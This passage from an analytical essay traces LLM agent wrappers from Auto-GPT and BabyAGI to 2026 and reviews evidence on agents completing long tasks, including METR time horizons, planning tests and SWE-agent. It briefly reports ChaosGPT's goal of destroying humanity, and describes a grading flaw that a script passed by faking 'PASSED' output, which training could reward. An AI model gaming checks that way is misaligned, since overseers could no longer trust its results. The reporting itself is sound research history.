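    result = model("Do this task", goal, notes, task)
    save result
    new_tasks = model("What else is needed?", goal, result, tasks)
    tasks = model("Put these in order", goal, tasks + new_tasks)
```

The same model therefore does three jobs, each with its own prompt. Suppose the goal is to choose a kettle and the first task is to draw up a plan. With the first prompt, the model writes the plan. With the second, it turns the plan into tasks such as listing five kettles, finding their prices and reading reviews. With the third, it puts the tasks in order, and the cycle starts again. The model retains nothing between calls, so only the task list and the saved results keep it working toward the goal.

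The design can fail because the task list may never empty. If each finished task adds k new ones on average, a list that starts with one task has about 1 + n(k − 1) tasks after n rounds, so it empties only if k is below 1. Chatbots are generally good at thinking of further things to do, which can push k above 1 and make the list grow as the agent works.

Auto-GPT lets the model choose a command in each round, such as searching the web, saving a file or running code. Before each command, Auto-GPT prompts the model to write its reasoning, a plan and some self-criticism, much like the thoughts in ReAct. By default, the user must approve each command, but a "continuous" mode skips this step.

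For long-term memory, both programs could use Pinecone, a database that finds text by similarity. Software converts each saved passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. To find notes for a new task, it converts the task in the same way and compares it with every saved passage. A common measure of the similarity between two lists u and v is

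cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The most similar passages then go into the prompt.

This addresses the objection to the AI Dungeon proposal of 2020, that something has to choose which notes to load, though it may not choose well. A commenter on Herd's post had read Auto-GPT's code and found that it added the label "Permanent memory:" to the prompt, followed by up to 2,500 tokens of related text, more than GPT-3's whole context window. The commenter thought this would suit a chatbot answering one question about technical documentation. Over many rounds, however, it could go badly wrong, because the wrong 2,500 tokens might outweigh the original instructions. The programmers later changed the label to "This reminds you of these events from your past:", which the commenter thought might make the model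 give the old text less weight.

### What users reported

Both programs were quick to make. Herd said that the first version of BabyAGI took about three days and that GPT-4 wrote all of its code. If so, Veedrac's story of a predictor that writes its own wrapper nearly came true within a year, although a person had asked GPT-4 for the wrapper. Herd thought the programs were limited and error-prone but would improve quickly.

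The wrappers also spread quickly, though their popularity doesn't show how much people used them. One commenter called Auto-GPT "super popular as a meme", since even people who couldn't program could run it. Another guessed that thousands of entrepreneurial programmers were already working on such systems and that there would be a hundred thousand within a month. But the commenter who had read the code skimmed Auto-GPT's GitHub page and found that the vast majority of people there were stuck on technical problems. The commenter added that people who could have solved such problems didn't get much out of the program.

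One user spent several days with both programs and was surprised at how hard it was to get useful work out of them. The programs went off track even on jobs that seemed easy for a language model, such as writing blog posts from a list of topics or book chapters from an outline. The same models had seemed much more coherent in conversation, and the user concluded that steady human hints and corrections had contributed more to that coherence than it had seemed.

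That remark points to a weakness in judging agents by how well chatbots perform. People using a chatbot reject bad answers and supply missing information without thinking of it as work. Removing the person avoids the delays that Gwern emphasised, but it also removes these corrections. In his chess example, the human player had become a source of mistakes, whereas in April 2023 the human user was apparently still catching the model's mistakes.

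The commenter who had examined the memory feature had watched Auto-GPT for hours "like a TV show" and enjoyed seeing it go off track. These reports come from a handful of enthusiasts on one forum, so they indicate what kinds of failure were common but not how often the programs succeeded.

Participants in the same discussion explained the failures in two ways. One argued that if GPT-4 had the raw ability to find its way through a long task, even a crude wrapper should bring it out, so Auto-GPT's failure was evidence against the whole approach, at least with models of that generation. The enthusiast replied by describing games of *Dungeons & Dragons* run with ChatGPT. Without a memory system, the game master soon lost track of the story. Periodic summaries helped a lot but lost detail at every break, and a second model that continually pruned the record worked more smoothly. The arrangement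 of the prompts clearly mattered there, although a game has a player who notices within minutes when something is wrong. Running GPT-4 on the same tasks in several wrappers would have tested the two explanations, but neither participant reported doing so.

### ChaosGPT and Herd's forecast

Somebody soon gave Auto-GPT the goals of destroying humanity and creating chaos, and called it ChaosGPT. A video showed its plans as it wrote them. Herd thought it was too stupid to get far. Another participant found that it meandered around its objective and made no meaningful progress, which was even less than expected.

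ChaosGPT is good evidence that someone will supply a harmful goal if doing so takes only a sentence, and that developers cannot rely on every user to be sensible, but it is weak evidence that anyone wanted the goal achieved. One commenter thought its maker was trying to be entertaining. Others wanted the maker prosecuted. Herd had mixed feelings because the demonstration might make the public more aware of the danger. One participant noted that OpenAI could at least stop an agent that depended on its service by cutting off access. No company could do this to an agent whose model ran on the user's own computers.

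Herd gave more weight to the success of the basic idea than to the poor results. He had expected people to build self-prompting systems, but he had not expected GPT-4 to make it so easy. He wrote that he was "suddenly unsure of everything" about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He forecast "an internet full of LLM-bots 'thinking' up and doing stuff within a year". He also saw some reason for hope, because these agents received their goals and wrote their plans in English, which people could read.

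Nothing so conspicuous happened that year. A reader later asked whether the forecast had come true and answered, "At least not obviously." Another commenter, apparently Herd himself, later wrote that progress had been a bit slower than expected, but that agents built on language models still seemed likely to be the first transformative and dangerous kind of AGI. Herd had mistakenly inferred that a useful product would soon follow because a demonstration could be built quickly. Kokotajlo's story avoided this mistake because he expected reliable results to remain difficult for years after demonstrations became easy.

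### Companies and self-hosted agents

Start-ups were already trying to make products from the idea. VentureBeat's *HyperWrite unveils breakthrough AI agent that can surf the web* described a browser extension with an agent that people could request early access to. Its developer, Matt Shumer, said that the company was concentrating on business productivity, and that relatives with no technical background were amazed when he showed it to them. Kokotajlo had predicted that demonstrations at this stage would impress relatives.

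By 2024 most of the industry was building agents. Lazar wrote that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia were working on agents that would serve at least as assistants, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Adept and several other companies were trying to build more autonomous systems. He did not think the models of that time could plan well enough to work reliably without supervision where the stakes were high, but he expected the money and talent involved to change that in the near to medium term.

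Users also kept building their own agents. The best-known example in 2026 is OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's computer, where it can work with files and other programs, and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps. The user chooses which company's model to connect. OpenClaw stores its memory in files on the same computer and can check at regular intervals whether anything needs doing.

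The timer is relevant to the 2023 complaint that language models "react to stimuli, then go silent again". Ordinary software can supply a stimulus every half hour, which looks like initiative from outside. Self-hosting also matters in practice to the argument about OpenAI's switch. A company can refuse to serve a dangerous agent if the model runs on its servers, even though the wrapper belongs to the user, but not if the user runs the model at home.

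### Curiosity, demand and delay

The gap between a model and its wrappers varied from weeks to years.

| Wrapper | Model it used | Gap after the model's release | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported command-line experiment | GPT-3, June 2020 | A few weeks, if the later comment is right | Curiosity |
| Shameem's AirPods buyer | GPT-3 | 12 months | Curiosity |
| WebGPT | GPT-3, with further training | 18 months | Research on accuracy |
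| Friedman's browser script | GPT-3 family | 27 months | Curiosity |
| ChatGPT plugins | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 4 months | A commercial product |
| Auto-GPT and BabyAGI | GPT-4, March 2023 | Less than a month | Mostly curiosity |

The number of people building wrappers increased more clearly than the speed at which they built them. The early gaps between a model's release and its wrappers partly reflect limited access, because OpenAI admitted only selected testers to GPT-3 at first. In 2023, a much larger group of developers was ready to try each new model and could copy earlier wrappers. The first command-line experiment, if it happened as reported, followed its model as quickly as Auto-GPT did.

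People without customers built most of the early wrappers. This strongly supports the claim that someone would build agents even if nobody could sell them, but it makes those wrappers poor evidence for Gwern's argument about competition. The evidence for that argument comes from Adept, the plugins and the companies on Lazar's list, all cases in which companies invested in agents before it was clear that the agents worked. Even these cases show that investors and managers expected demand, not that customers paid for results.

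The words "whatever the risks" are harder to test against these cases. The hobbyists mostly joked about damage to their own computers, and ChaosGPT was too weak for its maker to be taking much of a risk. OpenAI is the clearest early example of a builder that named a wider danger and proceeded. In its statement about WebGPT, it said that GPT-3 was not capable enough to do serious harm, and that this justification would weaken as models improved.

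## Whether wrapped models could complete long tasks

In 2023, people who ran Auto-GPT saw it stray from even easy tasks, and in Kokotajlo's story, models with this problem kept disappointing users until about 2025. Sceptics thought the cause was more fundamental than immature software. Some argued that a model that reads its own output will get stuck, others that small errors must eventually ruin any long task, and others that language models cannot plan at all. Researchers could test these arguments, because each implies something about which tasks agents should fail and whether better models would help.

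### Models that repeat themselves

Complaints about repetition date from the same time as the proposals for wrappers. In the 2020 replies to *From GPT to AGI*, the AI Dungeon guide's writer warned that GPT-3 already got stuck on phrases even when it wasn't given its own notes to read. Pinned text also leaked into the story. Choppy notes affected the style of the output, and a new character might have a name taken from the notes.

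*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) had already traced part of the problem to the software that picks the tokens. When that software always searched for the most probable continuation, GPT-2 got stuck repeating phrases, because each repetition made the next one more probable. Picking at random from the likelier tokens mostly stopped this.

That helped with repeated sentences, but an agent can also repeat a failed action in new words, as ReAct sometimes did in 2022. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, gave models many chances to do this. Each model ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee, and a run could use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong, for instance because it misread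 a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Some runs ended in a "meltdown" from which the model rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, so lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a likelier explanation for failures on long tasks. They gave models both the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. In each round, the model had to look up the numbers assigned to certain words and add them to a running total. Models made more mistakes when the context window already contained their earlier mistakes. One would expect this of a text predictor, because the most plausible continuation of a record full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that wrote out their reasoning before answering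 had much less of it.

The 2020 commenter had therefore identified a real weakness, which still spoiled some long runs in 2025. They were too pessimistic, though, in thinking that notes would be useless without close supervision. By 2025, models that reasoned before answering could recover from much of the harm, and a wrapper can in principle reduce it further by starting a new context window with a corrected summary.

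### Small errors over many steps

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the best-known objection into one line of algebra in 2023. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

LeCun concluded that models which write one token at a time become hopeless when their output is long enough, and that only a major redesign could fix this. His argument can also be applied to agents by counting actions instead of tokens.

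| Chance of error per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% | 138 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 693 |

The arithmetic is correct, and it explains how a model can look excellent in a short conversation and fail at a task that takes a day. But it assumes that every step has the same risk of error regardless of what came before, and that nobody corrects mistakes.

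An agent that can repair its errors is much more likely to complete a long task. If it makes an error in 1% of its steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. It then completes 500 steps about 61% of the time instead of less than 1%, even though it is no better at any single step. Programmers also work this way, since hardly anyone writes 500 correct lines at the first attempt.

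The assumption of equal risk matters nearly as much. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for the agent, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and the other half are hard, with a rate of 1.9%. The average error rate is still 1%, but the agent now completes about 30% of 500-step tasks, because it finishes 61% of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones. A customer who knew which tasks were easy could delegate only those.

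Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely. This doesn't change LeCun's formula, which assumes that the first error ruins the task. It does weaken the reply that agents can repair their mistakes, because an agent has to notice and fix a mistake while it is still in the context window.

Sinha and colleagues also used the formula to argue for optimism, since slow progress on short tests can coincide with fast progress on long tasks. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per step barely changes the score on a test of short questions, but it doubles the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing, from 69 to 138.

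For about two years, LeCun's argument was a good explanation of why agents did badly on long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do, described agents that seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with a lack of skill at single steps. But the argument never proved that agents would never be able to do long tasks, because it left out error correction, which is the main purpose of the loop in a wrapper.

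### Ord's half-life and its revision

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that something close to LeCun's formula fitted METR's results. He measured the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it, and supposed that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance,

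S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of up to 19 minutes, and 99% on tasks that take a person less than a minute. Ord thought the good fit hinted at a cause, which is that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them sinks the whole.

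In February 2026 he gave the model up. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credited an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had added one parameter, k, that lets the failure rate change during a task. In terms of the half-life,

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

With k = 1, this is Ord's old model. A value below 1 means the agent is less likely to fail in a late minute than in an early one. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and barely changed as models improved. The estimate for people was about 0.37. The table applies these values to an agent and a person with the same half-life.

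| Length of task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the half-life | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the half-life | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the half-life | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the half-life | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents therefore do far better on very long tasks than a steadily compounding risk of failure would predict, and worse on short ones. People's success rates fall less as tasks get longer. Ord thought this gap was important but did not claim to know its cause.

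An agent's failure rate can fall as it works without the agent becoming steadier. If some tasks suit it and others do not, runs on the unsuitable tasks tend to fail early, so the runs that survive are mostly on suitable ones. Figures in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* support this explanation. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were a coin toss, all six would have the same result on only about one task in 32. The agent's failures evidently depend heavily on the kind of task, so LeCun's formula, which treats failures as independent, describes them poorly.

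The revision shortens the tasks that an agent is predicted to complete very reliably. For an agent with a half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes, the constant-rate model predicts that the longest task it can complete 99% of the time is about two minutes. With k = 0.6, the prediction is about seven seconds. Ord warned against trusting either figure, because the curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% length about 20 times longer. He called such estimates "deeply uncertain" and noted that much useful work requires that level of reliability.

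### Stacking blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, raised a different objection with Karthik Valmeekam and other colleagues. They argued in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (2022) that a language model retrieves text resembling a plan without working out whether the plan would succeed. If so, a model could carry out every step perfectly and still fail because the plan was wrong.

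They tested this with Blocksworld, a standard exercise in automated planning research. A robot hand moves one block at a time and can't lift a block with another on top. Suppose block C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The hand has to put C on the table, then B on C, and then A on B. A careless planner might clear A and put it on B, which satisfies half the goal, but then it has to take A off before it can move B. The model received the rules in English with a solved example, and ordinary software checked whether its plan worked.

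In a larger round of tests in 2023, GPT-3 solved about 1% of 600 such problems and GPT-4 about a third. The team then renamed the actions and conditions, changing "pick up" to "attack" and "stack" to "overcome", for example. The logic was the same, and the names don't affect a conventional planning program, but GPT-4's score fell to about 4%. A person might also struggle with the renamed problems, so they test more than planning. Still, such a steep fall is hard to explain if GPT-4 was mainly reasoning from the stated rules.

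These scores are for a model that writes a complete plan and gets no feedback on it. The same team also tested a setup closer to a wrapper, in which checking software identified errors in GPT-4's plan and GPT-4 could try again, up to 15 times. With this feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of a set of 50 ordinary problems, but only 10% of disguised problems.

They then had GPT-4 check its own plans. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 55% of 100 problems when a second copy reviewed its plans, compared with 88% when it used the checking software. The second copy had approved most of the invalid plans. This matters for the reply to LeCun because an agent that catches nine in ten of its errors can work for a long time, but GPT-4 in 2023 caught far fewer without an outside check. Kambhampati concluded that language models should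 propose plans and reliable software should check them, which is itself a design for a wrapper.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning models", which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it within days. It solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones, of which earlier models had solved hardly any. It solved only 24% of the larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. It correctly labelled only about a quarter of the unsolvable problems as unsolvable, and usually offered a plan for the rest.

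A year later, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested GPT-5 on problems from several domains of a recent planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-regarded conventional planner. Disguising the names still lowered its performance, but by less than it had for earlier models.

Kambhampati and his colleagues were right about unaided language models from GPT-3 until the middle of 2024, and their explanation of why those models failed was well supported. Their objection mostly no longer applies to the reasoning models that agents now use. It still somewhat weakens the original forecast, because the models that overcame it were no longer trained only to predict text.

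### Web tasks and research questions

Two collections of tasks published in 2023 were closer than the Blocksworld puzzle to the errands customers want done. Both reported how people did on the same tasks.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains 812 tasks on working copies of familiar kinds of website, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. An agent might have to find an order and report what it cost, or change a project's settings. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions with short factual answers that require searching the web, reading files or combining several sources. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly.

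Most of these tasks take a person minutes, so length alone can't explain the failures. Agents in 2023 also failed at errands so short that compounding errors could be the cause only if the error rate per step was very high. Anyone who predicted that year that agents would soon take over office work was badly wrong about the date.

The scores then rose quickly. In January 2025 OpenAI reported 58% on WebArena for the model behind Operator, its browsing agent. A month later it reported 67% on GAIA for its research agent. Later that year a leaderboard run by Princeton researchers listed an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 75% on GAIA.

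Both tests have faults that make high scores less informative. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that WebArena's automatic marking had accepted "45 + 8 minutes" when the correct answer was 63 minutes. They estimated that such faults shifted agents' scores by a few percentage points, which is too little to explain a rise from 14% to 58%. GAIA's makers withheld the answers to 300 questions but published the rest, and an agent that can search the web might find the published answers. Agents did badly in 2023 even with these possible advantages, so neither problem changes the conclusion about that year.

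### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task an agent can handle. Scores on a fixed set of errands don't show this. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This is the same quantity as Ord's half-life.

METR's testers pay professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and average the times of those who succeed. They then put a model in a wrapper, sometimes a version of ReAct, and run it on the same tasks. Finally they fit a curve of the form

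P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, and says nothing directly about how long it runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The table combines values from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, with 80% horizons from two other accounts of METR's data. The GPT-5 horizon comes from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, and the horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview comes from Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

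| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes at first, about 3 hours on METR's later set of tasks | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | 16 hours or more | 4 hours |

In its 2025 paper, METR estimated that the length of tasks frontier models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. When Auto-GPT appeared, no agent could complete a task that took a person a morning, but three years later the best models usually could. This progress is the strongest evidence against the view that compounding errors would permanently prevent agents from completing long tasks.

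Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objected to the 50% standard in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, writing that a graph which demands only 50% success "does not address reliable performance. At all." The gap between the columns supports him. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80%, which still leaves a fifth of tasks failing, shortens GPT-5's horizon by more than four-fifths and Mythos Preview's by about three-quarters.

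However, the 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon, so reliability at a given task length has clearly improved. How much the remaining failures matter depends on the customer. Someone who can test software in five minutes may be glad of an agent that fails half the time, because a failed attempt wastes little of her time. An agent that transfers money needs to succeed closer to 99% of the time. METR doesn't report a horizon at that level because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

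### Measurements above 16 hours

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, testers need some tasks that it usually completes and others that it usually fails. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could show the upper limit of its ability. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In a post that Lee quotes, METR's David Rein insisted that the organization's warnings about noise were serious.

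The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) announced the larger set of tasks it has used since January, it reported that it had measured people's times on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other times were estimates. Paying several specialists to spend two working days on each task is expensive, and some specialists will not finish.

Two independent analyses indicate that METR's trend is much more reliable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who failed, whom METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

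Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the advance from GPT-4 to o1 was within the 2-to-30-minute range, and the later gains are more impressive than they look on the chart.

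METR's next update, in November 2026, added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warned, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These secondhand figures are plausible, since growth from 12 hours in February to 40 in September would mean a doubling about every four months.

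### Tidy tasks and real work

METR chose tasks that software can mark automatically, with clear instructions and no need to deal with other people. Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that this makes the benchmark nearly useless for predicting AI's effect on the economy, and that its sample of human testers was small and biased. He overstates the case, since the same tasks show large differences between models. But he also quotes METR as saying that very few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, and this limitation bears directly on compounding errors. An agent can break its code, read the error message and try again, so the horizons refute LeCun's argument mainly for work in which mistakes are visible and reversible.

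The measured horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons grew exponentially in most of them, but those for operating a computer through its screen were tens of times shorter than those for software. The web errands of 2023 and Kokotajlo's smart buyer both involve this kind of computer use.

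AI companies' internal figures allow a comparison with paid work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These agents finished fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon, although the best models had by then reached time horizons of a day or more on METR's tasks. Their success rate ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

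The gap looked even wider when the writer Ramez Naam used the 80% standard. He calculated that agents reach it only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous requests and broken tools. When he extrapolated from benchmarks, he got values 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference comes from how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's own researchers know their code and may work up to ten times faster, so a task that takes them an hour is harder. Naam acknowledges this, but even a tenfold adjustment would leave a gap of three or four times.

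He also concludes that progress on real work is much slower than the benchmarks imply. OpenAI's figures only partly support this conclusion, because success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. However, the figures are the company's own estimates and cover one unusual workplace.

The clearest remaining weakness is in work that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that for its November update METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, and it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. A finished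 agent doing such work also lacks the feedback it needs to fix its mistakes. A badly designed test, for example, produces no error message.

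## How much came from the wrapper and how much from training

The writers of 2020 to 2022 mostly expected that software around a predictor would make it act as an agent. By 2026 agents could finish tasks that take a person a day, but by then developers had changed the models as well as the software, so the agents' success doesn't by itself show that these writers were right about the cause.

An agent can improve in two ways. Programmers can build a better wrapper around a fixed model, for example by giving it clearer commands or a better memory, and leave its parameters alone. Or developers can train the model on tasks that involve acting, which changes the parameters. If S(m, w) is the score of model m in wrapper w, the gain from a better wrapper is

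S(m, w₂) − S(m, w₁),

and the gain from a better model is

S(m₂, w) − S(m₁, w).

The gains from the wrapper and the model may not simply add up, because a wrapper that makes a weak model much better may do nothing for a strong one. Comparing two finished models also doesn't isolate the effect of training to act, because a new model usually differs from the old one in size and in the text it learned from.

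### One model, three arrangements

SWE-bench contains 2,294 programming tasks taken from GitHub problem reports about 12 popular Python packages. The system receives a report and the package's code, and has to change the code to fix the problem. Grading software then runs the tests that came with the original programmers' fix.

In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo throughout and varied the software around it. In the simplest setup, search software picked out the files that looked relevant and the model wrote its change in one reply. In another, the model worked in a loop with an ordinary Linux shell. SWE-agent also used a loop of thoughts and commands, like ReAct, but its commands were designed for a language model. The percentages are shares of tasks solved, and "Lite" is a set of 300 simpler tasks.

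| Arrangement | All of SWE-bench | Lite | Average cost per solved Lite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved files, one reply | 1.31% | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Loop with a Linux shell | – | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 12.47% | 18.00% | $1.67 |

On the full set, the wrapper multiplied an unchanged model's score by more than nine. Just over half of the gain on Lite came from having a loop, and the rest came from the special commands. Yang and colleagues put SWE-agent's lead over the shell agent at 10.7 points, but that shell agent had no worked example in its prompt, while SWE-agent did. The lead is 7 points when both prompts include an example and 9 when neither does.

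The special commands made up for particular weaknesses in the model. A file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, and showing the whole file instead lowered the Lite score to 12.7%. An editing command ran a syntax check and rejected invalid changes. The wrapper also shortened all but the last five observations to one line each, and keeping the full history lowered the score to 15%. But with a search command that displayed matches one by one, the model tended to go through every match and solved fewer tasks (12%) than with no search command (15.7%).

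SWE-agent's result is the best support for the forecasters' view that agency would come from the wrapper, though GPT-4 Turbo had already been trained to follow instructions. SWE-agent still failed at seven out of eight tasks.

### How developers train a model to act

Training on agent tasks is reinforcement learning, and for programming it goes roughly like this:

1. Developers build an environment, which is a task together with a safe place to attempt it. It might be an isolated copy of a computer that holds a faulty program and a shell.
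2. The model attempts the task several times, in a loop much like ReAct's. The attempts differ because the software picks tokens partly at random.
3. Checking software marks each attempt, for instance with 1 if hidden tests pass and 0 if they fail.
4. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts, and less likely to write what it wrote in the failed ones.

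In a common version of the last step, N attempts receive marks r₁, …, r_N with average r̄, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to increase

Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) × log P(what the model wrote in attempt i).

A predictor's original training raises this same log-probability, but here the model wrote the text itself, and the text's weight depends on how the attempt turned out. If two of eight attempts pass, the average mark is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25.

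If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so training depends heavily on how often the model already succeeds. If all tasks were equally hard, a model that solves 1.31% of them, like GPT-4 Turbo with one reply, would fail all eight attempts about 90% of the time. At SWE-agent's 12.47%, this would happen about 34% of the time, so a good wrapper gives the model more successes to learn from. Starting from a good predictor also helps, since a network with random parameters would practically never repair a program by luck.

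In long tasks, a single mark at the end also has to cover hundreds of commands, some of which are useless even in a successful attempt. *SWE-MILE* (2026) tries to deal with this by giving credit for milestones along the way.

The check itself can also be flawed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a grading set-up that a script could pass without changing the faulty program, by replacing the computer's copy of Python with a file that printed "PASSED". The paper concerns testing, but in training the same trick would earn full marks, and the update would make the model more likely to use it again.

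In 2025, developers said they were training models on the kinds of tasks agents perform. OpenAI said in February that it had trained its research agent with reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks. In May, it said it had trained the model behind its Codex coding agent on real programming tasks, and that the model could run tests repeatedly until they passed. Kokotajlo had expected this training to come from games.

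According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its models learn to write private reasoning before each reply or command. The software keeps this reasoning in the conversation, and if the conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary. The models work the same way in OpenAI's products. They therefore learn to act with the loop and its memory in place, and a model trained in one kind of wrapper might do badly in a very different one.

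It is harder to establish how much of a new model's ability comes from such training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of work on pretraining (the initial training to predict the next token), reinforcement learning and alignment together.

### Stronger models in simpler wrappers

The team behind SWE-agent later abandoned most of its special commands. Its successor, mini-SWE-agent, has a core of about 100 lines of Python. It gives the model only a shell, and adds each command and its output to a record that it never shortens. The team explained that they had emphasized tools heavily in 2024, but that with more capable models "a lot of this is not needed at all".

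Results with this wrapper still rose on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked for clear instructions and fair tests. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8%. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% with the same wrapper. GPT-4 Turbo had solved 11% with a plain shell, but on a different selection of tasks, so the exact difference means little. Even so, the gap is far too large to be explained by the choice of tasks.

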